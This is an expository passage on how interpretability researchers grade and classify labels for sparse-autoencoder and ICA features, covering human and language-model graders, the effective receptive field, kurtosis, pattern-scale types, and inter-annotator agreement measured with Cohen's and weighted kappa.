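Other people might disagree with a score given by one author. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked a group of raters to judge features and neurons from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each feature or neuron, the rater saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and a set of passages shaded by its activation. The rater then wrote a description and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

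| How the researchers chose the units | Mean rating of neurons | Mean rating of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on guessing a person's profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features did better than neurons in every row, as in Jermyn's scores. But 52.8 for a random feature is a middling result and hard to interpret. Half the features might have been clearly interpretable and half uninterpretable, or all of them might have been vaguely interpretable. The scale from 0 to 100 also doesn't define what a 60 should look like, so one rater may give a 60 to a feature that another would give an 80.

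Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but they recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They expect a random sample of people would have varied more. Even these raters often made the mistake of labelling features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns".

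This mistake could have affected the ratings as well as the labels. The features that help the model match verbs to subjects are probably grammatical, so a rater who looks for a topic in their examples may find none and give a low score. That could explain part of the gap between 62.3 and 81.5. The mistake could also raise scores, because a rater who is sure of the wrong topic will call the feature easy to interpret.

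Two other studies from 2024, which share several authors, compared types of SAE using a coarser scale of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) tested Gated SAEs, which determine whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Half of the features came from Gated SAEs and half from ordinary ones. The raters saw them in random order, without knowing the type of SAE or the layer, and judged whether some explanation fitted each feature's behaviour, especially its strongest examples.

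The researchers counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They then compared each rater's answer for a Gated feature with the same rater's answer for an ordinary feature from the same place in the same model, so that a lenient rater wouldn't skew the result. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. This is weak evidence of a small advantage, and the researchers conclude only that Gated features are at least comparable. Only one rater judged each feature, so the study can compare types of SAE but can't show whether a second person would have given the same answer about a particular feature.

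*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to evaluate JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature counts as active only if its value passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, which gave 405 ratings. JumpReLU features did about as well as those from Gated SAEs and from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. With only 135 ratings for each type, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the share of "Yes" answers.

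Raters in the two studies chose from the same three answers, but they were asked different questions. In *Jumping Ahead*, they saw examples from the full range of activation and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it had one main meaning. A feature that responds to both water and the word "removed" could get a "Yes" in the Gated study, because a rater can explain it by naming both patterns, but it should get a "No" in *Jumping Ahead* because it doesn't have one main meaning.

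### Grades from language models

Language models now grade labels as well as write them. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 receives the passages that activate a feature and the output tokens it promotes and suppresses. It writes a label of a few words and grades it in the same reply. The instructions define three grades. "High" requires the passages and the output tokens to be coherent, repeated and specific. "Medium" is for plausible interpretations where some evidence is noisy, or where only the passages or only the output tokens are clear. "Low" is for weak, sparse or contradictory evidence.

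The model can also answer "Uninterpretable" when it finds no consistent pattern. According to the instructions, "forced labels are worse than honest abstention". This is a sensible precaution because a language model asked for a label will usually produce one. "Uninterpretable" features are also graded "Low", so a table of grades alone would not distinguish them from features with tentative labels.

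"High" is a stricter grade here than in ICA Lens. If a feature has a clear pattern in its activating passages but promotes a jumble of tokens, Liu and Han's annotators could give its label a high grade, while GPT-5.5 should give it "Medium" at best. This would happen more often in early layers, where the output tokens can be noisy according to the instructions, so the grade depends partly on the feature's layer.

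Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, had one language model grade 51 features of Pythia-160M and another check some of the grades. They chose features that stayed stable through most of the model's training. The first language model saw only the eight tokens that activated each feature most strongly and a summary of the tokens it promoted. It graded 20 labels high, 12 medium and 19 low, counting features it classed as artefacts as low. The study reports that 82% of labels have a high or medium grade, but this excludes 12 features that it counts as impossible to label. With those included, the figure is 63%.

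The second model received the same kind of evidence for 20 of the features, without the first model's labels or grades. The two models named the same concept for 18 features but gave the same grade for only 10. If both had assigned grades at random in the first model's proportions, they would have matched about 35% of the time, or on about 7 of the 20. With so few features, 10 matches are hard to distinguish from chance.

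In one disagreement, for example, all eight of a feature's top tokens were the Unicode replacement character, the symbol that software displays when it can't decode a piece of text. The first model labeled the feature "Unicode replacement-character noise" and graded the label low. The second labeled it "Unicode replacement / encoding-error characters" and graded it high. Both labels describe the same pattern, but the first grade seems to reflect whether the pattern meant anything, and the second how consistent it was.

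Stecher's team also removed the features from the model to see how much worse its predictions became. Removing the 19 low-grade features raised the model's loss by 0.91 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell to about 40% of what it had been. Removing the other 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The first estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55 and overlaps slightly with the interval for the second, which runs from −0.31 to 0.17. Depth doesn't seem to explain the difference, since 11 of the 19 low-grade features and 18 of the other 32 are in the same early layer. The difference might arise because the low-grade features are active on more of the text.

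If the result holds up, using grades to decide which features to ignore is risky. Someone who deleted low-grade features to make a circuit diagram easier to read could delete the ones the model depends on most.

### What a grade measures

ICA Lens defines "high" and "low" confidence by how much of a component's behaviour the label explains, and "medium" partly by how easy the pattern is to put into words. These often differ from how likely the annotator thinks the label is to be right, which is what the word "confidence" suggests. An annotator can be certain that a label explains only half of what a feature does, or see a pattern clearly and have no short name for it.

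A confidence grade gives little information by itself. One Qwen component has an easily understood label, "Memorized string in code snippet", but its grade is "low". Its excess kurtosis is 184, among the highest in the audit, so it evidently responds to something quite definite. The annotators may have been unable to tell which strings activate it, or they may have known that the label covered only some of the cases, but the grade does not distinguish between these explanations.

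Grades also depend on how difficult the component is to label. Of the 50 Qwen components in the audit, 31 have an effective receptive field of 3.5 tokens or less, and all 31 have high-grade labels. Of the other 19, which need more text, only nine have high-grade labels. The distribution of a component's values matters too. Six of the eight unclear components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which means their values are spread almost like a bell curve. Only one of the 127 high-grade components has kurtosis that low. Some of the unclear components may not have a meaning.

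Grading a label is also different from grading a feature. Liu and Han's annotators grade how well a label works, whereas the raters in Marks and colleagues' study scored how interpretable the feature seemed to them. A feature can be perfectly interpretable and have a bad label. Comparing the 85% share of high grades in ICA Lens with the mean rating of 52.8 for random SAE features therefore wouldn't show that ICA finds clearer features. The two studies also used different models, raters and evidence.

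### How to test the grades

A grade is useful if labels with better grades hold up better on new text. Liu and Han's second expert tested only the 127 labels with a high grade and rejected none of them. This result supports those labels, but it doesn't show whether they are more reliable than the 15 with medium or low grades.

A fair test would include labels of every grade, though unclear components with only a "?" have no label to test. The tester should receive the labels in random order with the grades hidden, and write the same number of prompts for each, say ten that should activate the component and ten that should not. The tester should also fix a threshold for activation in advance, such as the top-15 rule that Liu and Han use for the effective receptive field. If the grades are informative, the share of correct predictions should fall from the high grade to medium to low. Including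 some labels taken from the wrong components would help show how often a label succeeds by luck.

The audit's 150 components are too few to test whether grades predict success, because only seven labels received a low grade. If four of those seven passed, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. At that frequency, finding 50 low-grade labels would mean grading about 1,070 random components. Researchers could find them faster by searching components that need a lot of context, but they should then compare high-grade and low-grade labels within that group. Otherwise a high grade might appear to predict success only because most high-grade components respond to single words, which are easy to test.

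This would test only whether the grades rank labels in the right order, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A grade of "high" doesn't correspond to any number, so it can't be calibrated in this sense. Annotators could instead write down the share of new prompts they expect their label to predict correctly, and researchers could compare that figure with the actual share.

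A label can currently be graded "medium" either because the annotator was wrong about the pattern or because the wording fails to convey it. A small addition to the grading would distinguish these cases. The original annotator and a newcomer who has only the label could both predict which unseen passages activate the component. If the annotator does well and the newcomer does badly, the annotator understood the pattern but the label didn't convey it. If both do badly, the annotator was wrong about the pattern.

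## Recording the scale of a pattern: word, phrase, long-range, global

Two labels with the same confidence grade can describe patterns of very different scales. GPT-2 Small has a component labelled "Very" and another labelled "Geopolitical conflicts", both with the grade "high". The "Very" component responds to a single token, while the other may respond to the subject of a whole news report. Liu and Han's annotators record this difference as the interpretation type.

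They use eight types. The table gives an example of each type from the random audit and shows how many of the 50 components from each model are of that type.

| Type | What the component responds to | Example | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Surface features, such as capitals or initial letters | "Letter Z" | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Word | Mainly which token it is | "Very" | 23 | 15 | 16 | 54 |
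| Phrase | A short local construction | "Because of, As a result of" | 8 | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| Sentence | The structure or topic of a sentence | "If-condition" | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Long-range | Distant earlier words, or repetition | "Refer to a spokesperson" | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Global | Genre or general setting | "Immigration policy discussion" | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Position | Mainly where the token is in the text | "Early Doc Position" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
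| Sophisticated | A more conditional pattern | "Refer back to one of two recently introduced alternatives" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The separate counts come from Liu and Han's full list of components, because their summary combines the last four types. The counts total 143 because seven of the 150 components are marked only "?", with no type. The eighth unclear component, "Apostrophe with unknown pattern", has the type "long-range", so the annotators could evidently tell that it depended on distant text, but not what in that text mattered.

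Forms, words and phrases make up 69% of the components with a type. Gemma has more global components than the other two models, but with samples of 50 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Six of the types lie roughly on a scale of size. A form can be a single letter, and words, phrases and sentences are progressively longer. A global pattern can cover a whole document. Long-range patterns fit the scale less well, because they are distinguished by the distance between pieces of text. Gemma's "Repetition of prefix" component, for example, may depend on two short strings that are far apart.

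Position patterns and sophisticated patterns don't belong on the scale. An early-position component can respond to any word near the beginning of any kind of document. "Sophisticated" describes how complicated a rule is, and a complicated rule could apply to three words or three paragraphs.

The boundary between "sentence" and "global" is also unclear, because the definition of "sentence" includes topics. In Qwen, "Motor, Electromechanical device" has the type "sentence" and "Object in mechanical patent" has the type "global". A patent for an electric motor might well activate both. The definitions include no rule for when a topic is broad enough to count as global.

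### Measuring how much text a component needs

The type is a judgement, but the effective receptive field (ERF), which annotators use to decide how much of a passage to read, is a measurement. Liu and Han calculate it in four steps:

1. They find the passage where the component has its largest score, ignoring the sign, and note which sign it has.
2. They collect all the passages with the same sign and a score more than half as large. This evidence set usually contains about 20 passages.
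3. For each passage, they give the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They stop at the first length that makes the component one of the 15 strongest at the final token, with its original sign. If no length works, they record 11.
4. They average the results over the evidence set.

As a formula, with *E*ⱼ for the evidence set of component *j* and *k*(*p*) for the shortest length that works for passage *p*:

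ERF(*j*) = (1 / |*E*ⱼ|) Σ *k*(*p*)

Here is a small made-up example. Suppose a component's six strongest passages have scores of −20, +15, −14, −12, −11 and −8. The largest score is −20, so a passage needs a negative score larger than 10 in size to enter the evidence set. That excludes +15, which has the wrong sign, and −8, which is too small. Four passages remain. The strongest ends with "waiting in line to deposit a check", and shortening it gives these results:

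| Text given to the model | Component's rank at "check" | Sign | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | 48 | Negative | No |
| "a check" | 21 | Negative | No |
| "deposit a check" | 6 | Negative | Yes |

This passage therefore counts as 3. If the other three passages count as 2, 3 and 11, where 11 means that no length tested was enough, the component's ERF is (3 + 2 + 3 + 11) / 4 = 4.75. Yet three of the passages needed only two or three tokens, and none needed about five. A mid-range ERF can therefore come from a component that always needs a moderate amount of text, or from one that sometimes needs very little and sometimes a great deal.

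Values at the two ends are easier to interpret. An ERF of exactly 1 means the final token was enough in every passage. An ERF of 11 means every passage needed the full 11 tokens or failed, because the ERF is an average and no passage can count for more than 11. Liu and Han report these components as "11+". A component that depends on a word 12 tokens back would get the same value as one that depends on a word 500 tokens back.

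The ERF measures how much text is enough to bring a component back, which may be less than the amount that affects it. If three tokens are just enough to put a component in the top 15, its ERF is 3, even if the full paragraph makes its score several times larger.

The top-15 rule is also stricter in some layers than in others. When ICA does not converge on a full set of directions, Liu and Han's procedure halves the number of components and reruns it. Fifteen components are about 2% of a layer with 768, but about 4% of a layer with 384. The same pattern could therefore have a higher ERF in the larger set because more components could rank above it.

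The ERF can be misleading for position components because, as in context ablation, deleting earlier text also changes the token's position. One Qwen component is labeled "Post-title article start" but has an ERF of 1, even though a single token can't contain both a title and the first word of the article that follows. The change in position alone may be enough to activate the component. In its list of future projects, ICA Lens describes the ERF as a heuristic and proposes testing its robustness and comparing rules for when a component counts as recovered.

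### How scale changes with depth

Liu and Han calculated the ERF for components in every layer of the three models. In early layers, most components need only the token itself, though some already depend on context. Later layers have more components that need a medium or large amount of text, but still have many that need only one token. The components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers and less common towards the end.

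A component in a late layer can have a concrete meaning. ICA Lens' project page describes each layer as a mixture of scales. In the audit, Gemma has components for the words "change" and "out" in layer 20, and a component labelled "Letter B" is still among Qwen's five strongest in layer 21 at some occurrences of "bank" in the paragraph about Maya.

The global components in the audit are less spread out across layers, and the earliest are in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, layer 12 of Gemma and layer 18 of Qwen. There are only 15 of them, but the pattern makes sense, since a model has to combine information from many tokens before it can represent a genre. The seven long-range components are in layers 6 to 18, which fits the finding that the largest ERFs are common in the middle of the model.

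### Why local components have high kurtosis

Excess kurtosis is high when rare extreme values dominate a component's scores. It is calculated by taking the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, dividing it by the square of the variance, and subtracting 3, the value of this ratio for a bell curve. A score ten times as far from the mean as another contributes 10,000 times as much to that average, so a few extreme scores can determine the result.

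Imagine a component that works like a switch, with a score of 1 on a fraction *p* of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its excess kurtosis is:

1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6

If the switch is on for one token in ten, this is about 5. For one token in a hundred it is 95, and for one in 300 it is 295. The "after" component, at 298, is close to the last of these. Real scores vary more than a switch's, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

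The calculation suggests why components with high kurtosis tend to be local. A component for one word has scores near zero on almost all tokens and large scores on a few, while a component for a topic may have moderate scores throughout every document on that topic, so its largest scores stand out less.

Liu and Han found the expected negative correlation between kurtosis and ERF in all three models, with Spearman coefficients from −0.41 to −0.50. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and it would be −1 if components with higher kurtosis always had smaller ERFs. Squaring the coefficients shows that kurtosis accounts for about 17% to 25% of the variation in the ERF rankings.

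The relationship between kurtosis and the ERF has many exceptions. Gemma's "Get" component needs only one token but has a kurtosis of 4.4. Its "Citation marker" component has a kurtosis of 94 and an ERF of 7.5, probably because the pattern is rare but recognisable only from several tokens. Kurtosis is therefore a poor substitute for the ERF when an annotator is deciding how much of a passage to read.

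The relationship might explain an earlier result, cited by Liu and Han, that SAE features with higher kurtosis tend to get better automated interpretability scores. If those features are mostly local, their top examples show the trigger directly, and both people and language models can describe it easily. A good score would then partly reflect how short the pattern is. Liu and Han don't claim to have shown what causes the correlation. Depth could partly explain it, since each correlation covers all of a model's layers, and early layers may have both more local components and higher kurtosis.

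### When the type and the ERF disagree

Annotators could stop recording types if types were only a coarse version of the ERF. The audit lists both, and the table compares them for the Gemma and Qwen components that have a published ERF. The averages count "11+" as 11.

| Type | Components | Average ERF | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Word | 31 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
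| Phrase | 25 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Sentence | 14 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 11+ |
| Global | 12 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Long-range | 5 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 11+ |

The average ERF rises from words to phrases to sentences, as expected. The rise is weaker evidence for the types than it looks, because the annotators checked each component's ERF before labelling it, and someone who has just seen an ERF of 1.0 will be inclined to choose "word".

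On average, global components need no more text than sentence components, but the amount varies widely within each type. In Gemma, the global "Turkish language" component has an ERF of only 1.2, while the phrase component "Citation marker" has an ERF of 7.5.

Both results make sense once we separate the amount of text needed to trigger a component from the breadth of what it tracks. One distinctively Turkish word is usually enough to show that a text is in Turkish, although the language is a property of the whole document. The citation component tracks a very small pattern but needs more text to recognize it. Liu and Han's second expert revised its label to "pandoc-style citation marker digit", after the short codes that mark citations in Pandoc, a program for converting documents between formats. The component responds to a digit in such a code, but the digit looks like any other, so the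 model needs the preceding tokens to identify it as part of a citation.

Four of Gemma's components show that the two quantities can occur in any combination:

| | Narrow pattern | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Little text needed | "Data" (ERF 1.0) | "Turkish language" (ERF 1.2) |
| More text needed | "Citation marker" (ERF 7.5) | "UK civic info" (ERF 7.7) |

The type is meant to record how broad the pattern is, but annotators don't always use it that way. Qwen has a component labelled "Chinese atmospheric literary narrative character". As with the Turkish component, a single token can reveal both the language and something about the kind of text, but the Qwen component's type is "word", not "global". The second expert changed "Turkish language" to "Turkish-language token/subword", which would make "word" the natural type for the Turkish component too. The evidence would be the same, so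 the type evidently depends on how the annotator phrases the label.

The "Financial" component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small also has the type "word" in the analysis of Maya's paragraph. That type would be right if the component detected individual financial words, but if Liu and Han are right that it responds to financial context, its type should be "sentence" or "global".

Components for repetition are also given different types. In GPT-2 Small, a component labelled "Conditional repetition" has the type "sentence", while one for repeated section headers is "long-range". In Qwen, components that seem to have the same "Conditional repetition" label are "sophisticated". These components may differ in ways that justify the three types, but the labels don't show it. Searching the annotations for long-range components would miss some that probably depend on distant text.

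### Other ways to sort features

Researchers were sorting learned directions by scale before SAEs became the standard tool. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google that uses the context on both sides of a word. They learned one dictionary of directions for all the layers and sorted the directions into three categories: the meaning of a word in context, sentence-level patterns, and long-range dependencies.

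To see where each direction emerged, they averaged its 1,000 largest values in each layer. Directions that peaked in early layers usually corresponded to one meaning of a word. Those that peaked after layer 6 corresponded to phrase and sentence patterns or to something more abstract.

One early direction responds to "left" as a verb, as in "he left his family". At layer 0, its strongest examples also include left hands and the left wing of a political party. By layer 4, all the strongest examples are about leaving. The direction's value at that layer was enough to distinguish the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to identify parts of speech scored 96.3%.

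This category doesn't quite match the "word" type in ICA Lens, which is for components that respond mainly to the identity of a token. "Left" is the same token in "left hand" and "left home", so a component that responds only to the verb would have to use context. ICA Lens annotators might reasonably call it a phrase component.

Yun and colleagues also found that a direction's scale can change from layer to layer. One direction responds to unit conversions, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)", but this pattern appears only at layer 8. In layers 4 and 6, the same direction responds to brackets and numbers in other settings, including the names of actors in film casts. An annotator would label the direction as punctuation from the layer 4 examples alone, but as a phrase pattern from the layer 8 examples.

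ICA Lens avoids this difficulty by finding separate components for each layer. Researchers whose method shares features between layers have to check for it. *ScopeSAE* trains one SAE on activations from layers 3 to 11 of a Llama model, choosing for each token the layer that matters most to the model's prediction. In a sample of 100 features, 87 were each active in only one layer, so a single type could be enough for most of its features.

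Yun's team used LIME, a different method from the ERF, to find out which text matters. LIME weights each token in a passage by its contribution to the direction's value. In principle, it could show that a word 30 tokens back matters and the words in between don't. The ERF can't show this, because it keeps or removes everything before a certain point and stops at 11 tokens.

Bricken and colleagues distinguished context features, which respond to a kind of text such as DNA sequences, from token-in-context features, which respond to a particular token in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing. ICA Lens has no type for this combination. Qwen's component for "in" in software contexts would fit it, but has the type "sentence". Neither "word" nor "global" would have conveyed both that the component responds to one word and that the context matters.

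*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts features by how abstract they are, using a test for "high-level" features. The test uses ten passages, taken from different documents, in which a feature is strongly active. The feature passes if at least six of them share a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, is enough to explain them. A general interpretability score doesn't make this distinction. In ScopeSAE, for example, GPT-4o scores features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations are, so a feature for semicolons could score 5.

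A pattern's abstraction is different from its length. Gemma's "Same line ending in code" component is long-range, with an ERF of 5.7, but it would probably fail the test because it concerns a surface pattern. GPT-2 Small's "Dead, Killed" component has the type "word", but it might pass because several different words for death activate it.

The table shows roughly how the four schemes correspond. The last column is a prediction based on the wording of the test, because nobody has applied the test to these components.

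| ICA Lens type | Closest category in Yun and colleagues | Closest category in Bricken and colleagues | Would it pass the test in Wang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | None | None | No |
| Word | Word meaning, if the component separates meanings | Token-in-context, if the context matters | Usually not |
| Phrase | Sentence-level pattern | Token-in-context | Sometimes |
| Sentence | Sentence-level pattern | Either | Often |
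| Long-range | Long-range dependency | None | Only if the pattern is more than repeated text |
| Global | None | Context | Usually |
| Position | None | None | No |
| Sophisticated | Possibly long-range dependency | None | Often |

Few of the rows match closely, so counts from different schemes can't be compared. For example, sentence, long-range, global and sophisticated components together make up 30% of the components in ICA Lens that have a type. This figure measures something different from the shares of high-level features in *Beyond Token Scale*, even though it is close to one of them.

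### Does a longer input give broader features?

Wang and colleagues used their test to check whether an SAE learns more abstract features when it is trained on longer stretches of text. An ordinary SAE receives the activation at one token, while theirs receive the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained both kinds on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and sampled 1,000 features at random from each SAE. High-level features made up 17.2% of the sample from the ordinary SAE and 34.8% of the sample from an SAE trained to reconstruct the average activation of a passage.

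Pooling the text doubled the share of features that passed, but about 65% still failed. An average over a passage keeps information about its wording and formatting as well as its subject, so a feature can still respond to a common phrase or a style of punctuation. Annotators therefore can't assume that an SAE's features are global just because it was trained on long passages.

Some of the ICA Lens types are also hard to apply to these features. A feature that takes the average of a passage as its input has one value for the whole passage, so the annotator has no target token to inspect. Calculating an ERF would require a different procedure, since there is no final token at which to measure recovery.

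The same study shows that annotators can badly misjudge a feature's scale when they look only at natural examples. One pattern it tested was backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Such passages often contain words like "wait", so a feature that responds to that word will be active on many of them. An annotator might then label it "backtracking" and give it the type "sentence".

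Wang's team rewrote the test passages to separate the cue words from the reasoning. Some versions kept the change of plan but removed the cues, and others did the reverse. When the cues were missing, the best backtracking feature from the SAE trained on passage averages still detected 66% of the cases, while the features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%. One of the single-token SAEs had the best detection rate on the original passages, which covered backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning, so its dependence on cue words became visible only after the rewriting.

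An annotator could have used the ERF as an early check. If a supposed backtracking feature has an ERF close to 1, a single token is enough to activate it, and a single token can't contain a change of plan. The annotator should then test the feature on "wait" in a sentence with no reasoning. A high ERF would be less informative, because a feature can need several tokens and still depend on a fixed phrase.

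Breadth should be measured separately, and a method from Wang and colleagues might work. They calculate how often a feature is active in both of two neighbouring passages from the same document, then subtract how often it is active in both of two passages of the same lengths from different documents. The difference shows how far the feature persists through a document, beyond what its overall frequency would produce.

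To record the scale of individual components, the measure would need an adjustment for how often each component is active. Suppose a Turkish-language component is active in 1% of passages, and in both passages of 0.9% of neighbouring pairs. Chance would give 0.01% for pairs from different documents, a difference of 0.89 percentage points. A component for semicolons might be active in 50% of passages, and in both passages of 30% of neighbouring pairs, compared with 25% of pairs from different documents. Its difference of 5 points makes it look broader than the Turkish component only because semicolons are common.

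Dividing each difference by the component's overall frequency corrects for this. The Turkish component then has a value of 0.89 and the semicolon component 0.10. Researchers would also have to decide how large an ICA score must be for a component to count as active, because ICA scores are rarely exactly zero. They could then publish the persistence value next to the ERF. It would probably separate "Turkish language" from "Data", whose ERFs of 1.2 and 1.0 are almost the same.

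## How far annotators agree

Grades and types depend on who assigns them, so it matters whether a second annotator would make the same decisions. Researchers use the word "agreement" for at least four different results:

- two people, working separately, write labels that mean the same thing;
- two people put a feature in the same category, such as "word" or "phrase";
- two people give similar ratings, for example of how plausible a label is;
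- one person reads another's label and endorses it.

Annotators are least likely to agree when they write labels independently, because they can describe the same feature in many ways. They are much more likely to endorse an existing label, since they only have to find nothing seriously wrong with it. Experts could endorse 95% of the labels in a study even if they would have written the same labels far less often.

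### Agreement beyond chance

When annotators choose from a list of categories, they sometimes agree by chance. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to allow for this. (This Liu is not the co-author of ICA Lens.) The paper's system writes interpretations of SAE features in three parts: what activates the feature, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers experienced with SAEs judged the interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores.

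The researchers also classified the relation between each feature's input and output. They used "Equivalent" when both express the same concept, "Shift" when they express different concepts with a clear link, and "Break" when there is no coherent link. A feature that is active on "cat" and promotes "cute" would be a Shift. The researchers chose the same relation for 28 of the 40 features (70%).

Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement expected by chance:

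κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. To get the chance agreement *p*ₑ, we multiply the share of features that one annotator put in a category by the share that the other put there, and add up the results for all the categories. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often.

The two researchers had a kappa of 0.576. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

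*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.700 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.29

So they would have matched on about 29% of features by chance, and their actual agreement was 58% of the way from 29% to 100%.

We can also infer from the 29% chance agreement that the two researchers used the three categories in different proportions, since it would have been at least a third if the proportions were the same. For 40 features, the published figures fit only if one researcher chose the same category in all 12 disagreements and the other chose one particular alternative in at least 11 of them. For instance, one might have kept choosing "Shift" where the other chose "Break".

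The disagreements were therefore systematic. The researchers probably drew the line between two categories in different places, and a clearer definition might have removed most of the disagreement. Without one, any count of features in those categories depends heavily on who classifies them, because one researcher put 12 more of the 40 features in one category than the other did. Liu and colleagues report, based on a language model's classifications, that 70.7% of features with reliable input and output interpretations are not "Equivalent". The two researchers' own figures for their sample would differ by about 30 percentage points if the disputed line was the one around "Equivalent", but would hardly differ if it was the one between "Shift" and "Break".

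On a common verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". The boundaries are arbitrary, and the same kappa can come from very different patterns of answers. The two language models that graded 20 Pythia features gave the same grade to 10 of them, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.23.

### High agreement with a modest kappa

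Annotators can agree on nearly everything and still have a modest kappa if one answer is far more common than the others. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted words from news articles into 1,000 groups by how BERT's last layer represented them. Three annotators then studied 279 of the groups, deciding whether the words in each had something meaningful in common and, if so, naming it. The task was similar to labelling features, although a group is not quite the same as a feature.

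The annotators also decided whether a group could form a larger meaningful group with its nearest neighbour, as American and British rock bands could form "rock bands". Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement on both questions with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two annotators. The last column in the table was calculated by working backwards, as before.

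| Question | Average agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the group meaningful? | 91.7% | 0.61 | 79% |
| Can it combine with its neighbour? | 82.1% | 0.64 | 50% |

The annotators agreed more often on the first question but had a lower kappa for it. In the final answers, 87% of the groups were meaningful, so annotators who said "yes" almost every time would usually have agreed without looking at the words. A similar problem would affect the ICA Lens grades, since 85% of them are "high".

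These figures probably overstate how far the annotators agreed with one another. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final answer, which the team reached by resolving disagreements, rather than with the other two annotators. If two annotators say "yes", one says "no", and the majority wins, two of the three annotators match the final answer, but only one of the three pairs agrees. If a majority vote had settled every disagreement about whether a group was meaningful, the 91.7% would mean that pairs of annotators agreed on about 83% of the groups on average, with a kappa of only about 0.2. The team may have settled disagreements in some other way, so these are rough estimates.

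The kappas also cover only the yes-or-no questions, not the names. The annotators gave the groups 174 different names, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and each round of annotation started with a list of the names already in use. The list made the names consistent, but two annotators may have chosen the same name because it was on the list. Names with several levels do help in measuring agreement, because "sport" and "ice hockey" can count as a partial match.

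### Similar ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, which makes little sense for ratings. If one person gives a label 4 out of 5 and another gives it 5, they nearly agree, while ratings of 1 and 5 are opposites. Weighted kappa takes the size of the difference into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ)

In this formula, *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of features that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of ratings. With quadratic weights, the penalty is (*i* − *j*)², so it is 1 for ratings one point apart and 16 for ratings four points apart.

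Suppose one rater gives four feature labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their Spearman correlation is 1, because they put the labels in the same order. Ordinary kappa is −0.23, because they never give the same rating. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71, which reflects both the shared order and the constant difference of one point. Finding the best labels requires only the right order, but keeping every label rated at least 4 also requires the raters to be equally strict.

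The two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study also rated how plausible the proposed link between input and output was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa was 0.841 and their Spearman correlation was 0.865. These values are close, so neither researcher seems to have been much more generous than the other. Their ratings differed by at most one point for 37 of the 40 features. For 37 features, they also agreed on whether to give a rating of at least 4, with an unweighted kappa of 0.826.

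The two raters agreed well on plausibility but much less well on the type of relation, although they judged the same features. Liu and colleagues deliberately included interpretations that their system had scored low, middling and high. This choice made agreement on plausibility easier, because raters can agree more easily that a bad interpretation is worse than a good one than on how to rank forty good ones. With fewer bad interpretations in the sample, the same raters would probably have had a lower kappa for plausibility.

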